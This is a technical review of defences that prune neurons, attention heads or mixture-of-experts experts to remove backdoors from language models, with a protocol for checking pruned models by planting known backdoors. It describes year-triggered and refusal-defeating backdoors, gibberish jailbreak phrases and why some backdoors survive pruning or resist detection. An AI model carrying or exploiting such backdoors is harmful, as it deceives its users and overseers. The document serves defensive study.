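Several later papers include an attack called "Sleeper" or "SleeperAgent" that uses the current year as its trigger. The backdoor is planted in other models and often has a different purpose, such as making the model answer harmful requests. Pruning that removes one of these backdoors might not have removed the original backdoors.

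### Deleting neurons that clean text seldom activates

*SynGhost* (2024) tested a method close to the original proposal on a dense language model, one without separate experts. Sentence structure triggered the backdoor. The researchers gradually deleted neurons from every feed-forward layer according to their activation on clean text.

The backdoor remained effective until 45% of the neurons had been deleted in a model that detected offensive language, and 35% in one that classified film reviews. Accuracy on the ordinary task fell with further deletion, and once half the neurons were gone it was too low for the models to be useful. A defender would therefore have had only a narrow range in which to stop deleting neurons.

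Liu and colleagues could delete a larger share of a layer's neurons without losing much accuracy, probably because they pruned only one layer, while the *SynGhost* test pruned every layer. The language models may also have had less spare capacity.

Two features of the *SynGhost* test probably made pruning look worse. The researchers had designed the backdoor themselves and wanted to show it was robust. They also usually poisoned half of the training text, so the backdoor may have spread through more of the network than one learned from a few hundred documents would.

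### Pruning attention heads

An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the words of a text, so it always produces some output. A defender therefore can't pick out rarely used heads by counting how often they fire, and needs another way to tell which heads matter.

*Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning* (2024) introduced PURE, which uses clean texts to choose attention heads that poisoned texts may have affected, deletes them, and normalises the attention weights of the remaining heads. The paper reports that this lowered attack success on classification tasks without reducing performance on clean text.

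*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) describes PURE's criterion as variance. A head with low variance changes its behaviour little from one clean text to the next. This is perhaps the closest a head comes to being dormant, but such a head could be doing the same useful thing on every text.

They compared PURE with six other ways of pruning heads in BERT, a small language model that they trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. One backdoor responded to an unusual sentence structure and another to the style of the Bible or of poetry. The table shows how often the model labelled a negative review as positive when the review had the trigger.

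| Defence | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining only | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Retraining with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| PURE | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Deleting heads with the smallest gradients | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Deleting heads with the lowest variance, mostly in later layers | 37.4% | 33.0% |
| Deleting random heads and combining several models | 37.5% | 32.3% |

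Accuracy on clean reviews stayed between about 91% and 93%. Against the sentence-structure backdoor, the best pruning method in the table had an error rate ten percentage points lower than retraining alone. But raising the learning rate achieved most of that reduction without deleting anything, and deleting random heads worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest variance.

The gradient method is closest to the original proposal to prune rarely used neurons. It removes the attention heads whose weights have the smallest gradients on clean data, and an idle neuron's weights have a gradient of zero. But a head that already works well can also have a small gradient, so a small gradient does not show that a head is unused.

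Part of the remaining error of roughly 30% may have nothing to do with the backdoor. A model without a backdoor would also misread some reviews that a program had rewritten in biblical style, and the comparison doesn't include such a model to show how many.

### Finding neurons with a substitute trigger

Li and colleagues chose neurons by comparing prompts with and without a trigger. Their method, DeCNIP, doesn't need the original trigger, but it has to find a phrase with a similar effect. It starts with three exclamation marks and repeatedly replaces one token, looking for a phrase that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones.

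DeCNIP then measures each neuron's average activation on ordinary prompts, N, and on harmful prompts that contain the phrase, T. The ordinary prompts include both harmless requests and harmful ones without the phrase. The method selects a neuron if it meets either of these conditions:

- N and T are both positive, T − N > η, and (T − N)/N > λ
- N and T have opposite signs, and |T − N| > η.

Here η is the smallest absolute change that counts, and λ is the smallest relative change. With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, a neuron whose average rises from 2 to 4 qualifies, because its absolute change is 2 and its relative change is 1.

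A neuron whose average rises from exactly 0 on ordinary prompts to 4 with the trigger meets neither condition, because 0 is neither positive nor negative. DeCNIP would therefore miss a neuron that was completely idle until the trigger appeared, which is the kind of neuron the original proposal was most meant to delete. Exact zeros are rare in the gated models that Li and colleagues tested. But the method applies only the first condition to gates, so it also misses a gate whose average is slightly negative on ordinary prompts and positive with the trigger.

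DeCNIP multiplies the weights of the selected neurons by a small number instead of deleting them. The researchers compared it with several other defences on five models, each with four different backdoors. One of the other defences, here called "general pruning", is a compression method that removes individual weights when both the weight and its usual input are small. The table shows average attack success over the four backdoors. The DeCNIP column is for the original triggers.

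| Model | No defence | General pruning | PURE | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 54.1% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 37.0% | 58.9% | 52.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 25.6% | 14.4% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 32.5% | 30.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 3.1% | 0.2% |

The individual results average 3.4% on the triggers that DeCNIP found for itself. The paper's summary gives 2.9% because two of its averages don't match those results. DeCNIP reduced average attack success from 56.5% to 7.3% in a model with 70 billion parameters.

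General pruning is the closest of these methods to pruning by use, because weights whose input is always zero are among the first it removes. It roughly halved attack success in three models and did better in Llama-2, but hardly helped in Gemma, where two of the four backdoors became slightly more effective. It also reduced Llama-2's conversation score from 6.38 to 4.98 out of 10. PURE, which was designed for classifiers, reduced that score to 3.05, so it did not transfer well to a model that generates text. DeCNIP reduced it only to 6.19.

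DeCNIP changed only about 0.1% of each model's neurons, but at least some of these were probably important for ordinary work. In another experiment, Li and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' weights by a number close to zero, which is almost the same as deleting them. The models became much worse at conversation, programming and following everyday instructions, whereas deleting dormant neurons should have done little harm. This suggests that the backdoor was not a small, separate circuit, even though DeCNIP changed so few neurons. The researchers recommend multiplying by 0.1, although their list of settings gives 0.01.

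The neurons may be shared because the model can already answer requests, so these backdoors only have to stop it from refusing harmful ones. Li and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, the trigger made the model's internal activity for a harmful request more like its activity for a harmless one.

DeCNIP depends on the original trigger more than it appears to. The researchers accepted a phrase only if its success rate was at least 90% of the original trigger's, and a real defender would not know that rate. The phrases it found may also be general ways of defeating refusals, since the search is based on a technique for making models without backdoors comply with harmful requests. The phrases were mostly gibberish, unrelated to the planted triggers, and some worked better than the originals.

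Such phrases can still help against a backdoor that defeats refusals, because the phrases and the backdoor probably affect some of the same neurons. They may not help against a backdoor that makes the model insert a security hole into code, since the search is only for phrases that make harmful requests succeed.

Pruning was also unnecessary for Gemma and both Qwen models, where ordinary safety fine-tuning reduced average attack success to about 3% or less. The same fine-tuning left more than half of the attacks working in the two Llama models.

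### Backdoors inside experts

*BadMoE* describes backdoors placed in rarely used experts and reports that general pruning and fine-tuning did not remove them. In Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, pruning reduced attack success from 100% to 85.5%, and fine-tuning reduced it to 98.5%. The researchers tested these defences separately rather than combining them, as fine-pruning does. Their pruning method came from work on dense models, and they tested deleting whole experts in a separate experiment.

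The same pruning method worked much better against some other backdoors in Mixtral. It reduced the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a date from 99.0% to 11.0%, and of one triggered by "OpenAI" from 96.5% to 19.5%. The success rate of one triggered by "Bad Magic" fell only from 97.5% to 82.0%. The researchers had trained all of these backdoors into the same experts with the same amount of poisoned data, so location alone can't determine whether pruning removes a backdoor. These figures come from a single training run for each backdoor.

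*BadMoE* suggests that fine-tuning failed because few clean tokens reach the experts that hold the backdoor, so training hardly corrects them. This fits the argument about idle units, but in Mixtral these experts were used often. On ordinary prompts, the router sent about 20% of tokens to one and 22% to the other, when an even split would give each expert 25%. A better explanation may be that the model already answered clean prompts well, which left little error for training to correct.

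Researchers have also placed backdoors in experts that suit the task. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that such backdoors resisted defences that act on the text or the model, with 94.1% attack success on a news classification task. A defender who counted expert use on that task would probably find that these experts were used often and keep them, and deleting them would make the model worse at the task.

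The threat may be smaller than that figure suggests. *BadMoE* adapted this backdoor to a model with ordinary routing, where it succeeded less than 16% of the time in every test. The paper says the backdoor depends on special control of the router while the model runs. Someone who downloads only the weights and runs them with standard software might therefore be fairly safe from it. But *BadMoE* promotes a rival attack, and its adaptation of this one may not have been the most effective.

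*BadPatches* (2025) studied a vision model that cuts pictures into patches and routes them to experts, much as a language model routes tokens. The researchers pruned neurons inside the experts based on the neurons' activations, without removing any experts. Attack success fell by at most 2.4% at any level of pruning, while accuracy on clean pictures fell as low as 73.8%. After retraining, the model processed the patch containing the trigger less often.

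They attribute the failure of pruning to routing. The model routed the trigger to the same experts as the important parts of ordinary pictures, so the backdoor and normal recognition became entangled inside those experts. But pruning was equally ineffective against a backdoor that did not use the routing, so this explanation may be incomplete. For the proposal, this result means that counting neurons within experts can fail even when the backdoor was not designed around the experts. It does not show what would happen if a defender deleted whole experts.

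### Deleting the least-used experts

*BadMoE* also directly tests pruning by usage on Mixtral and on OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer. The test counted how often the router chose each expert, removed the rarely chosen ones, and then measured attack success. The defender did not need to know the trigger, the backdoor's layer or the experts involved.

In the harsher version, they deleted every expert that handled fewer than 25% of tokens in Mixtral, or fewer than 12.5% in OLMoE. Each threshold is the share an expert would handle if tokens were spread evenly, because Mixtral uses two of its eight experts for each token and OLMoE uses eight of its 64. The rule therefore deleted every expert with below-average use, probably at least half of the total, and most of those were not dormant.

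The gentler version ranked the experts by their use on 100 clean prompts and disabled the two least used in each Mixtral layer and the eight least used in each OLMoE layer. The router then chose only from the remaining experts, as if the disabled ones had been deleted.

| Model and treatment | Attack success | Helpfulness (1–10) | Summary score | Product classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, untreated | 100% | 5.89 | 38.2 | 74.8% |
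| Mixtral, below-average experts deleted | 0% | 3.27 | 29.8 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral, least-used quarter disabled | 18.0% | 5.30 | 36.0 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE, untreated | 100% | 5.43 | 31.6 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE, below-average experts deleted | 0% | 2.93 | 5.9 | 24.0% |
| OLMoE, least-used eighth disabled | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.1 | 47.0% |

Deleting experts based on how often they were used removed these backdoors, or nearly did. Each measured success rate of zero comes from 200 test prompts, so the true rate could be up to about 2%. The harsher version of the method ruined both models. The gentler version worked best in OLMoE, where it removed almost all of the backdoor's effect but lowered the summary score by 30%. Counting expert use on a wider range of text might have kept some of the experts that summaries depend on.

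Another experiment suggests that much of this damage was unnecessary for removing the backdoor. When the researchers zeroed the outputs of only the two experts that held the backdoor, attack success on triggered prompts fell from at least 98% to zero in Mixtral, OLMoE and a DeepSeek model. Zeroing two other experts had almost no effect. Replacing the two backdoored experts with their original versions also stopped the attack, but a defender needs a clean copy of the model to do that. A defender who doesn't know which two experts hold the backdoor has to delete many harmless ones to be reasonably sure of removing both.

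The trial also shows why the choice of threshold matters, since a defender who deleted only experts with a firing rate below 0.1% would have left all of these backdoors in place. Even in OLMoE, the two experts that held the backdoor received 1.9% and 0.3% of ordinary tokens, though they were among the less-used experts in their layer.

Triggered prompts in the calibration traffic might not have protected those experts from deletion. When every prompt in a sample contained the trigger, the experts that held the backdoor still had below-median use. A trigger is only a few tokens long, so most tokens in a triggered prompt are ordinary ones that are routed to other experts. This would help a defender who ranks experts by use and deletes the lowest, but not one who deletes only experts that were never used.

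But a change of task could protect them. In another test on OLMoE, the two experts that held the backdoor handled about 4% and 10% of tokens in general instructions, below the even share of 12.5%. In conversations to be summarised, they handled 72% and 55%, more than any other experts in the layer. The backdoor still worked on 499 of 500 triggered instructions. A defender who measured usage only on general instructions might consider deleting these experts, which would badly damage the model's summaries. If the calibration traffic also included plenty of conversations to summarise, the experts would look essential and the backdoor would stay.

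The trial tested only part of the proposal. The researchers deleted experts according to relative use, without first testing the effect of removing only dormant ones. They also measured the models without retraining them after the deletion. Retraining might have recovered some of the lost ability, especially in OLMoE after the gentler deletion, which left little of the backdoor.

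## Testing whether a pruned model is clean

Someone deciding whether to accept a pruned model usually has the model and a report that its accuracy has hardly changed, but not the trigger for any backdoor. The report is not evidence that pruning removed a backdoor. A better test is to plant known backdoors in similar models, prune those models in the same way, and see which backdoors survive, though the result applies only to backdoors like the planted ones.

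### What unchanged accuracy can hide

A test result favours the view that a model is clean only if a clean model is more likely to produce that result than a backdoored one. In symbols,

odds of clean after the test = odds before × P(result if clean) / P(result if backdoored).

Attackers train backdoored models to match clean ones on clean inputs, so both are very likely to pass an accuracy test. Passing therefore barely changes the odds that a model is clean. Pruning by use doesn't change this, because it deletes units that clean inputs seldom need.

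The tester would learn much more from measuring attack success. But unless a scanner has found the trigger, they can show that attack success has fallen only for backdoors they planted themselves.

Overall accuracy can also hide harm to the model. If one of C equally common classes loses δ points of accuracy, the overall figure falls by only δ/C. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) repaired backdoored image classifiers with several methods. For each method, they kept the version with the highest clean accuracy among those with attack success of 10% or less, and only then looked at individual classes. These are their averages for a fixed-patch backdoor on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

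| Repair | Attack success afterwards | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Change in the worst class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining alone | 1.8% | −0.58 | −13.7 |
| Fine-pruning | 3.7% | −0.55 | −16.0 |
| ANP | 5.7% | −1.91 | −52.0 |

ANP did the most damage to the attacker's target class, but in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the target class never had the largest loss. Different methods also tended to harm different classes, so a tester can't pick out in advance a few classes that are likely to be harmed.

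Some of these losses are noise, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. The largest of 100 noisy changes will look bad even if the repair harmed no class in particular. Retraining alone had a worst-class loss of 13.7 points, so deleting neurons may account for little of fine-pruning's 16.0-point loss. ANP's 52-point loss is too large to plausibly be noise.

### Planting backdoors to see what survives

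The test has four steps.

1. Take a model of the same design and similar size and training to the suspect, from a source the tester trusts, and make copies of it.
2. Plant a different backdoor in each copy. Train one more copy for the same time on the same material without any triggers.
3. Prune every copy with the procedure, calibration traffic and repair data used on the suspect. Whoever does this must not know the triggers or see the attack success rates.
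4. Measure attack success, clean accuracy and performance on rare cases, such as uncommon languages and tasks, before and after pruning.

The third step prevents testers from adjusting the deletion threshold until the planted backdoors disappear, which nobody could do with a real suspect model. Using the same data also matters because *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) concludes that removing backdoors still depends heavily on having adequate clean data.

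The copies also have to resemble the suspect model closely, because pruning that removes a backdoor from one model can fail on another. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted the same fixed-patch backdoor in two models that describe pictures in words. In LLaVA-1.5, fine-pruning reduced attack success from 99.4% to 0.6%, while retraining alone left it at 98.4%. In Qwen3-VL, fine-pruning left it at 96.9%, while retraining alone reduced it from 99.8% to 59.0%.

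Planting the backdoor in the suspect model itself would avoid this problem, but removing the planted backdoor would not show that the original was gone. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes an attempt to clean a document-search model by adding a second backdoor and then training the model to forget it. The second backdoor worked 100% of the time after planting and 0% after the forgetting step, but the original persisted. This defence did not involve pruning, but pruning could also remove the planted backdoor and leave the original if the two used different units.

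The planted backdoors should vary in their triggers, their effects and the way they enter the model. Abad and colleagues found that researchers have tested the vast majority of defences only against attacks that change the labels of training examples, mostly with simple, visible patches. A more varied set for a language model would use a fixed phrase, a topic, a writing style and a date as triggers. It should also include backdoors that share units with ordinary behaviour, because pruning failed against those in the 2018 defence-aware test. Hughes and colleagues built another hard case by training models so that their activations on poisoned examples matched those of clean models.

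Triggered prompts should also come from outside the data used to plant the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues used requests from one dataset to train backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and the backdoors also worked on requests from three other datasets. A pruned model might behave well on the original requests and still misbehave on new ones.

### Three controls

Even a large fall in attack success doesn't show that deleting rarely used units caused it. It helps to compare the pruned model with three other copies: one left unpruned, one retrained without pruning, and one with the same number of randomly chosen units deleted from each layer before the same retraining.

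The numbers below are invented. Four copies of a language model each have a different backdoor. The first four columns of figures show attack success. The last two columns are averages over the four copies, and questions in Icelandic are the rare case.

| Treatment | Backdoor A | Backdoor B | Backdoor C | Backdoor D | Clean accuracy | Icelandic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 98% | 97% | 96% | 7% | 91.0% | 78% |
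| Retraining alone | 95% | 4% | 90% | 3% | 91.2% | 77% |
| Random pruning, then retraining | 93% | 3% | 12% | 3% | 89.8% | 71% |
| Pruning by use, then retraining | 3% | 2% | 10% | 2% | 90.7% | 44% |

The bottom row shows low figures for all four backdoors after pruning by use, but only backdoor A is good evidence that counting how often units fire found the right ones. Backdoor D hardly worked even in the unpruned copies, so its low final figure isn't evidence that pruning removed it, and the tester should leave it out. Retraining alone removed backdoor B. Random pruning weakened backdoor C almost as much as pruning by use did, so counting added little.

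Pruning by use lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points and Icelandic accuracy by 34 points. The random pruning control removed the same number of units but lowered Icelandic accuracy by only seven points, so most of the Icelandic loss came from choosing units that ordinary traffic seldom uses. The tester would want to add Icelandic to the calibration traffic, prune again, and check that backdoor A still disappears.

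A single draw is not enough to test random pruning. In a related experiment, Yang and colleagues removed randomly chosen directions from the change that fine-tuning had made to a model's weights. Attack success afterwards ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the draw. For the fixed-patch backdoor, it averaged 70.7% over five draws, with a standard deviation of 39 points. They removed directions in the weights, not neurons, but random pruning of neurons could vary just as much.

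Retraining needs the same data, learning rate and number of steps in every row, and its effect on accuracy needs a separate check. When Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on questions about pictures, neither retraining alone nor fine-pruning produced an acceptable model. Retraining alone reduced the fixed-patch backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2%, but it also lowered the model's score on clean questions from 84.2 to 58.0. The fine-pruned model scored 87.8 on clean questions, but the backdoor still worked 94.3% of the time.

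### What 20 successes prove

Before starting, the tester should define survival, for example as attack success more than five points above that of the copy without a backdoor. Suppose that 20 planted backdoors of one family all work before pruning and none survives it. The reasoning is the same as for units that never fire in a sample. With no survivors among n independent backdoors, the 95% upper limit on the share p that could survive is

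p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 20, p is about 0.14, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 14% of backdoors in that family would survive. If one of the 20 had survived, the limit would be about 22%. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 backdoors with no survivors, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

The 20 backdoors have to come from separate training runs. Testing one backdoor on 20 prompts measures how reliably that backdoor works, not how often pruning removes backdoors of its kind. Splitting the 20 among several families also weakens the result for each family. With five backdoors from each of four families and no survivors, the upper limit on the survival rate for any one family is about 45%.

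The test provides no evidence about backdoor families it didn't include. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 5% chance that the suspect model had a backdoor of the tested family and a 5% chance that it had some other kind. If 14% of backdoors in the tested family could survive pruning, the chance that one remains is 0.7%. The other 5% is unchanged, so the total is still as high as 5.7%. Doubling the number of planted backdoors from the same family would reduce the total only to about 5.4%, so adding a new family to the test is usually more useful.

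When a defence is tested on simple backdoors, a failure is more informative than a success. Hughes and colleagues think that companies would probably never deploy models with backdoors as easily planted as theirs, but that a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones too.

### Whether the backdoor comes back

A backdoor may stop working after pruning even though much of it remains. If pruning deletes the last neuron in a chain that detects the trigger, the earlier neurons may still respond to the trigger, and a little training could connect them to the output again. The relearning test checks for this by briefly retraining the pruned model on a few triggered examples. If the backdoor returns much faster than a clean model would learn it, pruning suppressed it without removing it.

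In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on five existing methods for repairing image classifiers. They retrained each repaired model for five passes through 1,000 pictures, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. For comparison, they retrained two other models in the same way: one that never had a backdoor, and a backdoored one that they had repaired using the real trigger with correct labels. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 for these two models and for ANP, the only pruning method among the five.

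| | Fixed patch | Noise blended into the picture | Different for each picture | Patch, with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered pictures used in retraining | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| ANP, before relearning | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| ANP, after relearning | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| Never backdoored, after the same training | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Repaired with the real trigger, after relearning | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

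ANP had removed all four backdoors by the usual measure. Training on just five triggered pictures then completely restored the fixed-patch backdoor, although training on the same pictures did not create a backdoor in the model that had never had one. The other repair methods did about as badly.

The test only works with a small number of triggered pictures. Min and colleagues note that ten pictures with the fixed patch would have significantly raised attack success in the clean model too, and the test could then not have distinguished a model relearning the backdoor from one learning it for the first time. A tester should therefore try different numbers on the clean copy first and use one too small to teach it the backdoor.

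The model repaired with the real trigger shows that a lasting repair is possible. Defenders don't normally have the real trigger, so Min and colleagues developed another method that uses approximate triggers recovered from the model. With this method, attack success after relearning averaged 4.6% in the same network. But *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that Min and colleagues' method did not reliably prevent relearning for three other kinds of backdoor.

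These results matter even if nobody plans to retrain the pruned model on poisoned data, because Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the repaired models' weights. They made small additional changes to triggered pictures, which raised attack success by 66 points on average but had little effect on a clean model.

ANP deletes sensitive neurons instead of dormant ones, so this is only indirect evidence about pruning by use. Yang and colleagues later ran a relearning test on fine-pruning itself, using LLaVA-1.5 and two backdoors. As few as 50 poisoned examples restored high attack success. They did not test a model that had never had a backdoor, so some of this success could come from learning the backdoor anew. A model repaired by their own method relearned much more slowly from the same examples, which suggests that fine-pruning had left traces of the backdoor. However,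 the repaired model is not a proper control, because the repair itself may have made the backdoor harder to learn.

The relearning test requires examples that contain the trigger, so a tester can run it on copies with a planted backdoor but not on a suspect model whose trigger is unknown.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test of this kind. Goldwasser and co-authors proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computation to solve. Their two main results differ in what the tester can see.

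One backdoor method applies to any model. An efficient tester who can only send the model inputs and read its answers cannot find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This result does not cover a tester who counts how often units fire, because counting requires access to the weights.

In the other result, the tester can see everything about the finished model, including its architecture, weights and training data, and the attacker controls only the random numbers used in training. This result is much stronger, but it covers only certain methods that learn from randomly generated features, and current language models do not learn that way. Where it applies, no efficient test can reveal the backdoor, and that includes a histogram of how often each unit fires.

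A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, but it may still be removable, because a treatment could make both models safe. For example, a defender could discard all the weights and train a new model on trusted data with fresh random numbers. The oblivious methods that rebuild answers from ordinary inputs achieve something similar for simple tasks without a new training run.

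Pruning by use might also remove an undetectable backdoor, but only by luck, since the usage counts would look like those of a clean model. The tester also couldn't confirm that the backdoor was gone. If an efficient test could tell the pruned backdoored model from a pruned clean one, then pruning followed by that test would efficiently tell the original models apart, which the theorem rules out.

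These limits don't apply to every backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model learns a rule for recognising triggers from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the defender needs examples that include the trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger doesn't have them. Kaneko also notes that the proof covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor.

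### Warning signs

Some of these signs appear only in the planted copies, and others in the suspect itself.

| Warning sign | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier can't provide the unpruned model or explain how they pruned it | Nobody can repeat the procedure or measure what it changed | Treat the model as untested |
| A planted backdoor survives | The procedure misses at least one kind of backdoor | Reject the pruned model, or try another defence and repeat the whole test |
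| Retraining alone works as well as pruning | Deleting units added nothing against these backdoors | Compare rare-case results, and consider retraining the original without pruning |
| Random pruning works as well as pruning by use | The counts did not locate the backdoor | Don't take the usage histogram as evidence of safety, and try another way of ranking units |
| A planted backdoor returns much faster than the clean copy learns it | Pruning suppressed the backdoor | Treat the procedure as having failed, even if attack success was zero before relearning |
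| One class, language or task loses far more than the average | The calibration traffic probably neglected it | Restore the deleted units, add the missing material and count again |
| The model repeats itself, invents words or fails to stop | Pruning removed units that much of the model depends on | Go back to the original file, and exempt super experts and other essential units |
| The model complies with more harmful requests | Pruning may have removed units needed for refusals | Keep the model out of use, add harmful requests to the calibration traffic and prune again |
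| In use, the router repeatedly scores a deleted expert highly enough to select it | The inputs contain a trigger or a legitimate subject that the calibration traffic missed | Save the inputs, read them, and run them through the original model in isolation |
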